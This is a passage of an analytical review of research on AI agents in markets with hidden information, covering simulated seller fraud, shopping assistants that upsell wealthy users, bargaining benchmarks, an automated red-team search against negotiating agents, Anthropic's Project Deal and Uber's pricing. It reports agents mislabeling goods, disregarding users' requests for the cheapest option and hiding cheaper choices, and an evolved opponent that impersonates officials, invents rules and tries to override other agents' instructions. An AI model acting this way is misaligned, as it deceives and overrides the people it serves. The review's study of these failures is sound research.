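Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulate an online market called TruthMarketTwin in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, all running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, trade for ten rounds. Sellers decide whether each item is of high or low quality and, separately, how to advertise it. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's past ratings, but learn the true quality only after they buy. The platform sets the price according to the advertised quality.

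| Item | Cost to make | Price | Worth to buyer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $2 | $8 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |

The seller's gain from lying depends on what the seller would otherwise have done. If the seller had to label the same low-quality item correctly, each side would gain $1, so lying moves $5 from the buyer to the seller. If the seller would have made a high-quality item instead, the seller earns only $2 more by lying, but the lie costs the buyer $8.

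Lei and colleagues compared two sets of rules. In one, the only check on sellers was a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating that appeared after a delay. In the other, a seller could also attach a warrant to a listing, staking $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A seller caught this way lost $2 on the item, and the buyer ended up $3 ahead. If buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims, sellers earned less on average by lying about a warranted item than by honestly selling a high-quality one.

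| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Honest high-quality items | 216 | 365 |
| Low-quality items sold as high | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Because the payoffs are fixed, the effect of forced disclosure can be calculated. If the 46 mislabeled items in the ratings-only market had carried honest labels, and everything had still sold, sellers and buyers would each have gained $1,005. Mislabeling therefore shifted $229 from buyers to sellers, or about 19 percent of the sellers' profit. Lei and colleagues attribute 22.6 percent of profit to dishonest sales, but that figure includes the $1 per item that sellers would have earned with an honest label.

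Warrants made buyers $709 better off, but only $127 of this came directly from less lying, so a regulator who tracked only false claims would miss most of the benefit. Nearly all of the remaining $582 came from sellers making more high-quality items, which is also why sellers earned more while lying less.

The published totals also imply that no seller lost a stake, because they add up only if each of the 14 remaining lies earned the full $6. The paper doesn't make clear whether sellers lied only about items without warrants, buyers did not challenge the lies, or the totals leave out penalties.

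These sellers exploited their advantage far less than they could have. Only 13 percent of sales were dishonest, even though buyers bought every item on offer, whatever the seller's ratings. A seller who spent its whole $18 budget on nine mislabeled items would have earned $54 in a round, compared with $16 from four honest high-quality ones. The sellers had been told that buyers might not buy everything and that good ratings could attract them, so honesty may have looked more profitable than it was. Buying was still reasonable, because with this many honest sellers, an item advertised as high quality gained its buyer $2.60 on average.

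The sellers looked worse when asked about their plans. In interviews outside the game, every seller in every round said it would switch to low-quality items if the market were about to close. But the sellers were not asked how they would label those items, and the question presented the switch as the way to maximize profit.

The size of the warrant effect is uncertain. In a separate set of ratings-only runs, sellers listed an average of 132 mislabeled items, almost three times as many as in the comparison above. In another experiment, Lei and colleagues opened a message channel between sellers and used it to announce higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. They expected this pressure to encourage fraud, but under ratings alone, the number of mislabeled items sold fell to between 7 and 10 per run, and buyers gained between $1,351 and $1,447. Warrants raised buyers' gains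 by only about $100 to $150, and in the price war they barely reduced lying. The channel and the bad news were introduced together, so it's unclear which made sellers more honest.

Warrants also work only if buyers can recognize a false claim after the purchase. In markets for expert services such as repairs, a customer may never find out whether the work was necessary or whether they were overcharged, and so may not know when to challenge. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates such markets with GPT-5.1 as both expert and customer.

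### An assistant that knows its user's finances

A personal assistant has another kind of private information. It may know all the options on the market, while its user sees only the ones it recommends. It also knows a great deal about the user. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants treat rich and poor users differently. They ran 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programs.

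The users were 32 fictional people, all named Alex. Each had one of two levels of five attributes (finances, employment, health, life events and neighborhood), and the 32 profiles covered every combination. In each trial, the agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The list and prices were the same for everyone, so an agent could affect what users paid only through its choice of options. Priyanshu and colleagues took the average price of the five and computed

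gap = average price recommended to the 16 wealthy users − average price recommended to the 16 poor users

Each wealthy user had a poor counterpart with the same other four attributes, so the matched runs differed only in the user's finances.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where enough of their answers were valid. The next table gives the gaps for seven of the models. The first two columns of figures show results when the agent could look up all five attributes, and the last two show results when the researchers blocked one of them.

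| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Insurance, employment hidden | Insurance, finances hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $317 | −$9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $246 | −$3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $195 | $1 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $210 | −$1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $171 | −$14 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $105 | $1 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $77 | −$7 |

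GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87 percent of trials but hardly used them when recommending flights. An auditor who logged only what data an agent reads would therefore learn little about how it treats people.

Most of the gap came from higher prices for wealthy users. Flights recommended to them cost an average of $85 more than when the agent knew nothing about the user, while those recommended to poor users cost $51 less. Recommended insurance cost an average of $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poor users, though the $14 drop was small enough to be chance.

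### Asking for the cheapest flight

The figures above are averages over four kinds of request: a neutral request, a request for the cheapest option, a request for the best option, and a request with a firm limit. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, although the list included a flight for $91. The models seldom mentioned weighing price against anything else and usually did not disclose that a cheaper flight existed.

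Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that agents override their users' preferences in most cases, but the $208 gap is the largest of the three they report for this request. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, the model with the largest gap overall. A firm price limit, such as "under $200" for a flight, brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that many agents follow a clear instruction about price and steer mainly when the user hasn't given one.

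### Hiding the data

Blocking the financial attribute almost eliminated the gap, while blocking employment made it larger for most models. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents put more weight on the remaining signs of wealth. They also argue that hiding individual attributes is not enough, because an agent can infer a user's wealth from related facts such as job or neighborhood.

That is plausible for real people, but the experiment can't show it. The profiles cover every combination of attributes, so a senior executive is as likely to be poor as rich. When the financial attribute is hidden, nothing else in a profile indicates its value, so the gap between rich and poor users has to disappear even if the agent steers users heavily based on their job or neighborhood. A near-zero gap is not evidence that hiding financial data would protect real users, whose jobs and neighborhoods reveal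 something about their wealth. A better test would hide users' finances and measure the gap between executives and hourly workers, or use profiles in which attributes are realistically correlated.

In other trials, the agents had to learn about users from an inbox of ten emails. When they could see only the subject lines, no model had a clear gap. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open two emails, its gap for flights was $248, larger than with the full profile, but the gap fell to $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with gaps of $175 and $91. When limited to two emails, Gemini opened the two financial ones in 97 percent of trials. Inferring the user's finances from these was fairly easy, since the one about the user's tax filing mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or an income of $31,400.

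### Who gains from the steering

An agent that recommends a $600 flight keeps none of the money, and Priyanshu and colleagues do not assume that the agent has goals of its own. The experiment also included no sellers. The value of private information is therefore undefined here, because there is no payoff to compare. If real users followed the advice, the extra money would go to airlines and insurers, even if they had done nothing to get it.

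The gap also does not measure how much users lost, because wealthy users may prefer more expensive options. The options they were offered were better as well as more expensive, with more direct flights, better cabins and lower insurance deductibles. A human travel agent who knew the client might recommend the same. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this reading for neutral requests and say that they did not measure whether users were better or worse off. They treat only the cases where the agent disregards an explicit instruction as clearly against the user's wishes. Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, argues in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that access to an inbox is not permission to override its owner's spending priorities. By that standard, an agent can act wrongly even if the user loses no money.

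A forced-disclosure run with real users could help separate the two readings. Every agent would have to show the cheapest suitable flight next to its own recommendation. If wealthy users still chose the more expensive flight, the agent had probably guessed their tastes correctly. If they switched to the cheaper one, the price difference would be a reasonable estimate of what the concealment had cost them.

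The beneficiary is easier to identify when the company that runs the assistant sells advertising, as OpenAI began to do in ChatGPT in January 2026. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, study cases where the best answer for the user is not the most profitable one for the company, such as when a sponsored product costs more but is otherwise the same. Most of the 23 leading models they tested recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently favored it, according to a summary in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Sellers can also profit without paying for placement. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can infer what a user would pay from how a shopping agent describes that user, even if the agent never states a limit. In that case, the agent's openness with the seller can cost its user money.

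*Just Ask for a Table* tested prompts that a user without technical skills could type to avoid sponsored recommendations. This comes close to a forced-disclosure run, except that the user forces the disclosure. As the title suggests, the remedy is a short request for a table. The most effective prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. These figures measure recommendations, not purchases, so estimating users' savings would also require knowing how many would have bought the sponsored flight.

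## Tests against a computed equilibrium and against trained opponents

A matched run can show whether information helped or hurt an agent, but not how well a competent agent would have used the same information. Poker researchers answer such questions by comparing a program with a computed equilibrium or by training an opponent to beat the program. Both methods now exist for language models, in bargaining as well as poker.

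### A negotiation with a known solution

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they never agree. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The seller starts out thinking the two levels are equally likely. With the best order sizes, the contract creates an average surplus of about $2,160 if demand is high and $960 if it is low.

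The instructions also tell both agents how patient each side is. With each further round, a side's payoff shrinks to 90 percent of its value if its patience is 0.9, and to 40 percent if its patience is 0.4.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard solution for games with several moves in which someone has private information. It consists of a strategy for each side and a belief for the uninformed side after every move. Each strategy must be a best response at every point in the game, given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

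A buyer with high demand may want to pretend its demand is low, because the seller can't charge as much to a business that will sell only 40 units. Suppose the buyer's patience is 0.4, the seller's is 0.9, and the buyer makes the first offer. If the seller knew the demand, the buyer could keep about 16 percent of the surplus, or $338 when demand is high. A high-demand buyer that ordered 40 units on a low-demand buyer's terms would make $390. In equilibrium, a low-demand buyer therefore orders only about 38 units, which costs it less than $4 and is enough to make imitating it unprofitable for a high-demand buyer.

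The buyer's first offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts that offer. If the seller makes the first offer, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. On average, agreement takes 1.25 rounds.

The language models took 2.98. This figure and most of the others come from the main experiment, 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. The agents made a deal 98.9 percent of the time and realized 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. Delay removed another 21 to 34 percent, depending on the patience settings. A round takes a language model only seconds, so Liang and Xu treat that loss as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses.

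Sellers caused some of the delay by opening with an average order of 60.5 units, which was halfway between the two demand levels and so suited neither. But extra rounds don't always mean weak bargaining. When GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini negotiated with each other, GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller and earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini in the same role.

Buyers mostly did not lie about demand. Another language model classified their messages and found that buyers with high demand revealed it or hinted at it in 48 percent of their turns, withheld it in 48 percent, and posed as low-demand buyers in 4 percent. When the classifier also considered their private reasoning, it found that they tried to pass for low-demand buyers in 14 percent of turns. They did so least often, in 9 percent of turns, when the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the only setting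 where the disguise would have been profitable. This suggests that the models had learned the idea of hiding high demand but not when it is profitable.

### Contracts that lose money

The agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. The flagship models never broke this rule. Among the mid-tier models, 0.6 percent of deals lost money for one side, and among the weakest model from each company, 19.2 percent did. Two older models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 percent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 percent), made nearly all of the losing deals. The third model in the weakest tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason, and its rate was 2.9 percent.

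Buyers signed such contracts in 5.1 percent of deals and sellers in 1.4 percent, even though only buyers knew the demand. A seller can check a contract by multiplying the quantity by $30, but a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. One buyer knew its demand was low but still offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, having miscalculated in its reasoning that this left a small profit.

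### Patience and the choice of model

The next table compares the buyer's surplus share in equilibrium with the average among the language models.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |

The models responded to patience in the right direction but stayed much closer to an even split than in the computed equilibrium. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in buyers' shares. However, the four factors they analyzed (patience, model tier, level of demand and who makes the first offer) together explain only 15 percent of the total variation, so patience explains about 14 percent of it.

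They suggest that a firm could tune the patience figure in its agent's prompt. Five of the nine models earned more as buyers when the prompt understated how patient the firm was. But in the experiment both agents saw the figure, so changing it also changed what the seller was told about the buyer. A firm would not normally show its prompt to the other side, so the gains might differ in practice.

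When each model bargained with its own copy, buyers took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max buyers took the most, at 91 percent, but much of that came from how poorly Qwen3-Max sells. Against sellers running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same buyer took only 59 and 61 percent. An auditor who tested Qwen3-Max only against itself could therefore overestimate how well it exploits what it knows about demand.

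Liang and Xu's results for individual models do not support their statement that the three companies keep the same order when the agents can exchange only numbers. Without messages, the average buyer's share rises to 52 percent for OpenAI's models and falls to 46 percent for Google's, and only Qwen keeps its rank.

Distance from the equilibrium is also a poor guide to how well an agent bargains. Of the three flagship models that played each other, Gemini 3 Pro was furthest from the equilibrium share as a buyer, and it earned the most.

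### What the buyer's secret was worth

Liang and Xu call their method an equilibrium-referenced audit. It measures how much surplus the agents create after allowing for delay, how they split it, and how often they sign contracts that lose money. It does not isolate what the buyer gains from private information, because the seller did not know the demand in any negotiation.

On average, buyers took 8.3 percentage points more of the surplus than in equilibrium. This excess almost disappears when both sides are equally patient, so it more likely comes from a general tendency toward even splits than from buyers exploiting their private information.

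In equilibrium, the secret has almost no value to the buyer. When the seller makes the first offer to the impatient buyer and knows the demand, the buyer gets 6.25 percent of the surplus. When demand is hidden, a low-demand buyer waits one round and then takes 15.6 percent, but the delay reduces the value of that share to 40 percent of what it was, which is again 6.25 percent of the surplus. The seller's payoff falls from about 94 percent of the surplus to 76 percent. The buyer also gains nothing from the secret at the other patience settings.

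Whether language models behave like this is unknown. Finding out would take matched runs in which the seller also learns the demand.

### Scoring every decision

An agent can do poorly because it misjudges what its opponent holds, or because it judges correctly but doesn't act on that judgment. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tried to separate these faults. They tested three fairly small open models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on five games: Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, and miniature versions of Liar's Dice, the bidding card game Goofspiel, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's stones. The opponents were a program that always bets, one trained against itself, an equilibrium player, and one designed to play a best response to an equilibrium player.

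At every decision, the model chose a move. In a separate request, it stated how likely it thought each of the things the opponent might be holding. The main runs covered almost 1.2 million decisions. Kingston and colleagues computed the correct probabilities for an opponent who plays the equilibrium, and scored each stated belief by its distance from them:

distance = half the sum, over everything the opponent might hold, of |stated probability − correct probability|

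The distance is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the High/Low betting game, the equilibrium player always bets with High and bluffs one time in three with Low, so after a bet the chance of High is 75 percent. If player 2 still says 50 percent, the distance is 0.25.

Kingston and colleagues then checked whether each move was a best response to the belief that the model had just stated.

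| Model | Average distance of beliefs | Moves that fit the stated belief | Rate for random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.250 | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.283 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.288 | 43.1% | 37.5% |

The last column is needed to interpret the one before it, because when there are two legal moves and one is best, a random choice fits the stated belief half the time. OLMo's moves fit its stated beliefs at nearly the same rate as random play would.

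The three models' beliefs were more accurate than those of a player who gave every possibility the same probability, which would have been about 0.35 away from the correct answer. But all three did worse than a player who worked out the correct odds at its first decision in a hand and never revised them, which would have been only 0.17 to 0.18 away. From the second decision on, when the opponent's moves had revealed something, the models were off by about 0.42, roughly as much as a player who ignored those moves. They seem to have learned very little from watching their opponents, which is the main way to discover what the other side is hiding in a bargain.

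The scores treat a belief as correct if it matches equilibrium play, but only one of the four opponents played the equilibrium. Against a player who bets every hand, a bet reveals nothing, so the right answer in the High/Low game is 50 percent, which the scoring would count as an error of 0.25. The scoring does fit the question the models received, which told them to assume an unexploitable opponent. But the request for a move did not describe the opponent, so a model whose move did not fit its stated belief may have been assuming a different opponent when it chose the move.

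### Why a win rate hides this

The poker results show that an agent's winnings can reveal little about how it plays. In Kuhn poker, OLMo made the same move in a given seat whatever card it held. Yet 83 percent of its moves were worth within 0.01 of the best available move, by the equilibrium player's valuation. The share was slightly lower for Qwen (78 percent) and Mistral (80 percent), which mostly responded to their cards.

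Such a habit does a player little harm until an opponent notices it, as with the candid player in the High/Low game. Luck makes bad play even harder to detect, because bad decisions still win some hands.

Other poker benchmarks do not make this distinction. Kingston and colleagues mention the *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, which measures winnings against a near-equilibrium program after correcting for luck, and *PokerBench*, which compares each decision with the one a poker solver would make. Neither records the model's beliefs at the time of each decision.

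OLMo's pattern of play also depended on how the researchers sampled its answers. In the main runs, they always took the most likely answer. When they allowed a little randomness, OLMo's moves in Kuhn poker began to vary with its card. The distances of the stated beliefs hardly changed, so that finding is more robust.

Kingston and colleagues withheld 57 of their 180 belief scores, mostly because a model had not seen enough different situations to show whether it responded to them. To see whether the models learned an opponent's habits, they compared the first 1,000 hands with the next 1,000 and found no clear change. They then tried the same comparison on a program built to adapt. Against the opponent that always bets in Kuhn poker, the program's winnings rose from 0.14 a hand in the first hundred hands to 0.34 afterward, but the comparison barely showed the increase because the program learned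 so early. The test could not have detected adaptation in a language model either, and an auditor who skipped this check would have reported that the models do not adapt.

The scored property called "value of information" concerns information that an agent could go and find, not private information that it already has. Only Dark Hex offered a way to measure it. Random play captured 33 to 41 percent of the available value, and Mistral captured 43 percent. Qwen captured 100 percent, but only by repeating one move that happened to work. When its prompt included a record of earlier hands, it began to vary its moves and captured 39 percent. These results don't show that the models can tell when information is worth seeking.

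### An opponent trained only on profit

Most real negotiations are impossible to solve as games. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) instead searched for an opponent that earns as much as possible from a particular agent. The opponent was GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its written instructions. Timbers and colleagues had earlier searched for such opponents in poker and Go by training a neural network.

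1. Start with instructions that describe the game and tell the opponent to maximize its own payoff.
2. Write three variants of each set of instructions.
3. Play each variant several times against the agent under test, which stays the same throughout, and average the opponent's payoff.
4. Keep the four variants that earned the most and go back to step 2.
5. After five rounds, take the most profitable one.

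Nobody labels a message as deceptive or unfair at any point. A tactic survives if it makes money.

In the main test, two players divide 100 units. Each has a cost of 30 that the other does not know, and either may make proposals for up to ten turns. Their gains add up to 40 if they agree, and both get zero otherwise. The table shows average gains over 20 fresh games before and after the search. The last column gives the agent's result after a defensive step described below.

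| Agent under test | Opponent, before search | Opponent, after search | Agent, after search | Agent, after search and defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

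Before the search, every agent got close to an even split. Afterward, the opponent gained 65 against GPT-OSS-120B with a 95 to 5 split. The agent received 5 units against a cost of 30, so it lost 25, although it could have refused the deal and lost nothing. The two gains in any deal add up to 40, so the agent loses whenever the opponent gains more than 40.

GPT-5.2 seems to have held up best, with the opponent's average just below that line. Refusing more often protected it, even though the deals it accepted were worse than those that MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.6 accepted. The two gains after the search add up to only 26 in GPT-5.2's row, compared with 40 in every other row. A deal always creates 40 and a refusal creates nothing, so GPT-5.2 must have agreed in 13 of the 20 games (65 percent). In those 13, the opponent gained about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. The published confidence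 interval for the opponent's average, 25 to 53, is almost exactly what 13 such deals and seven refusals would produce.

The search also worked in the other three games: an auction, a sale, and a project that two players pay for together. In the project game, the opponent got GPT-OSS-120B to pay the entire cost of 100 for a project worth 70 to the model.

### Information, error and deception

These losses have little to do with private information. The agent did not know the opponent's cost, but it knew its own, and that was enough to see that a share of 5 is worse than nothing. An opponent bargaining as hard as possible with a careful agent could gain at most 40. For GPT-OSS-120B, the remaining 25 can only come from the agent's mistakes. The search therefore measures something like exploitability, and its result is only a lower bound, as with any learned opponent. Wang and colleagues also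 never varied or revealed the hidden costs, so the experiment can't show what knowing them would have been worth.

Some of the tactics that survived were ordinary hard bargaining, such as extreme opening offers, false deadlines, short lists of bad options and questions about the agent's limit. Others involved pretending to be an official, inventing rules or penalties, and misdescribing how the game calculates payoffs. Wang and colleagues write that the opponent did not rely mainly on prompt injection. However, they sorted the tactics into groups, and in each of the four games at least one group consists of attempts to override the agent's instructions. They do not report how much of the profit came from these attempts. The distinction matters because a filter that blocks injected instructions would stop these attempts but not the other tactics.

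For the defensive step, Wang and colleagues took the games in which an agent had done worst, had the same model summarize its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its prompt. All six agents then made a gain on average, but the best result was 9.30 units, less than half of the 20 units in an even split.

More importantly, those results come from games against the same opponent whose tricks were used to write the rules. A new search against the improved agent might find other tricks. Wang and colleagues address this in one sentence, without figures, saying that preliminary evidence shows the agents still do well in most settings but need further rounds of training in a minority. They also don't report how the improved agents treat an honest partner, and an agent that has learned to distrust everything could lose good deals.

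### What each test requires

| Test | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu's audit | The rules, both sides' payoffs, the uninformed side's starting belief, and a computed equilibrium | Whether a gain came from private information or from a weak counterpart |
| Kingston and colleagues' scoring | A game small enough to solve, and an agent that answers questions about its beliefs at every move | Skill at exploiting an opponent who does not play the equilibrium, and beliefs that the agent does not state |
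| Wang and colleagues' search | Many games against an unchanged agent, and a record of the tester's own payoffs | Any weakness that the search does not find, and what the agent takes from its customers |

Of these, only the search would be practical for an outsider facing a shop's live sales agent. The outsider could pose as a customer and would know what it paid and what the product was worth to it. The equilibrium audit would require the shop's costs and a solvable model of the negotiation, and the belief scores would require the sales agent to explain its guesses about the customer after every message.

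Like other measures of exploitability, though, the search would show a regulator only how much a ruthless customer can take from the shop. A firm runs the same search against the public when it repeatedly rewrites its sales agent's instructions and keeps whichever version earns the most. It could end up with an agent that uses false deadlines and invented rules, even if no one asked for them. To learn how much of the added profit depends on private information, an auditor could repeat the search with a seller that does not know what each buyer would pay and compare the two results.

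## Evidence from real trades and deployed pricing systems

Nearly all the experiments described so far used invented goods and customers. There is much less evidence from real trades, and very little of it measures what anyone gained from private information. The main sources are an office marketplace that Anthropic ran and investigations of Uber, Instacart and Google, whose pricing systems have more information than the people who deal with them. Only the Anthropic marketplace used language-model agents that bargain.

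### A marketplace with better and worse agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their answers went into their own agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

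Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market was real. Its agents all used Opus, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey before learning which market was real and how the markets differed.

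The next table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
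| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so the price differences are fairly large. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but it did not control which deals took place. If Opus agents found more eager trading partners, the estimates overstate how much better Opus bargained. Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, but the two averages cover different items, which may explain part of the gap.

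In all four markets, each agent knew its own owner's limits but not the other side's. Because this never changed, the price differences measure a gap in capability, not the value of private information. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking $60 and attracting several interested buyers, while Haiku asked $40 for it and settled for $35. The higher opening price would explain much of that difference even if neither agent knew anything about the buyers.

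Anthropic did hide from participants how good their own agents were. To measure the value of this information, it would have had to tell some participants which model they had and let them respond, perhaps by setting stricter limits or withdrawing from the market.

Participants do not seem to have noticed their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and each end meant the deal was unfair to a different side. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06, though deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages. Participants also ranked their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. This split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to show that people can't tell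 the difference. If 70 percent of people truly preferred the Opus result, a test on 28 of them would fail to detect that preference about half the time.

Still, these participants could compare the results of all four markets, while someone who sends out one agent and gets one result has much less information to judge it by. A regulator who waited for complaints might therefore receive very few.

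Telling a weak agent to bargain hard does not clearly help, either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for them did not pay less. In Anthropic's book exchange, Project Swap, the choice of model also mattered more than the instructions.

### Fares that Uber drivers cannot see

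Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in the UK, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers cannot see the fare in the app, and Uber bars them from asking passengers about it, so they know only their pay while Uber knows both amounts.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford used data protection law to obtain drivers' records. People in the UK can demand a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and the researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that makes such requests for gig workers. They analyzed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fares and payments had no shared trip number, so the researchers matched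 them by the time of each entry.

Uber's average cut stayed at 25 percent after the change, but it varied widely from trip to trip. The median rose from 25 to 29 percent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Uber's average percentage cut per trip can stay the same while its share of total fares rises. If Uber takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34 percent. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger percentage when passengers paid more.

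They also calculated how much Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip, before its other costs. This rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70, but dynamic pricing may not be the main reason. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was 20 percent for the first year of that period. If driving was spread evenly over the period, the rise in commission to 25 percent would alone make the later figure about 10 percent higher. UK consumer prices also rose by about a fifth between the two periods. The paper mentions adjusting drivers' pay for inflation but doesn't mention adjusting this figure. If it is unadjusted, and fares kept pace with prices, the higher commission and inflation would account for most of the increase.

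Uber drivers' inflation-adjusted hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues caution that passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The drivers who volunteered their data may also have had more trouble with the company than most.

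Uber had already responded to press reports of cuts as high as 47 percent. A spokesman said that its cut was not that high when averaged over a week and had been stable for many years. The unchanged 25 percent average supports the claim of stability, as the researchers acknowledge. In the US, *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects trip data for labor organizers, found an overall cut of 30 percent across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers.

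None of these figures shows what Uber gains by hiding the fare. Uber removed fares from drivers' weekly reports when it introduced dynamic pricing, so the figures can't separate the effect of hiding fares from the effect of the new prices. A driver who could see that Uber was keeping half the fare might refuse the trip, or might accept it for lack of a better offer, in which case the large cut would reflect market power. Uber began showing drivers its average weekly cut in December 2024, but the study's records end that month, so they can't show whether this changed anything. A weekly average also doesn't show drivers which trips have the largest cut.

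Binns and colleagues come closer to measuring information in one part of the study, where they trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, such as its distance and the time of day. A model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average would have. The researchers conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

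Their own results cast doubt on this, because a model trained on trips from 2017 explained 79 percent of the variation in 2023 and 83 percent in 2024, so the old patterns had evidently not disappeared. Another possible explanation is that in February 2022, the field in Uber's records that had contained the passenger's fare started to contain something else. That could have spoiled a model trained on 2022 data even if pay had stayed predictable.

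### Instacart's price tests

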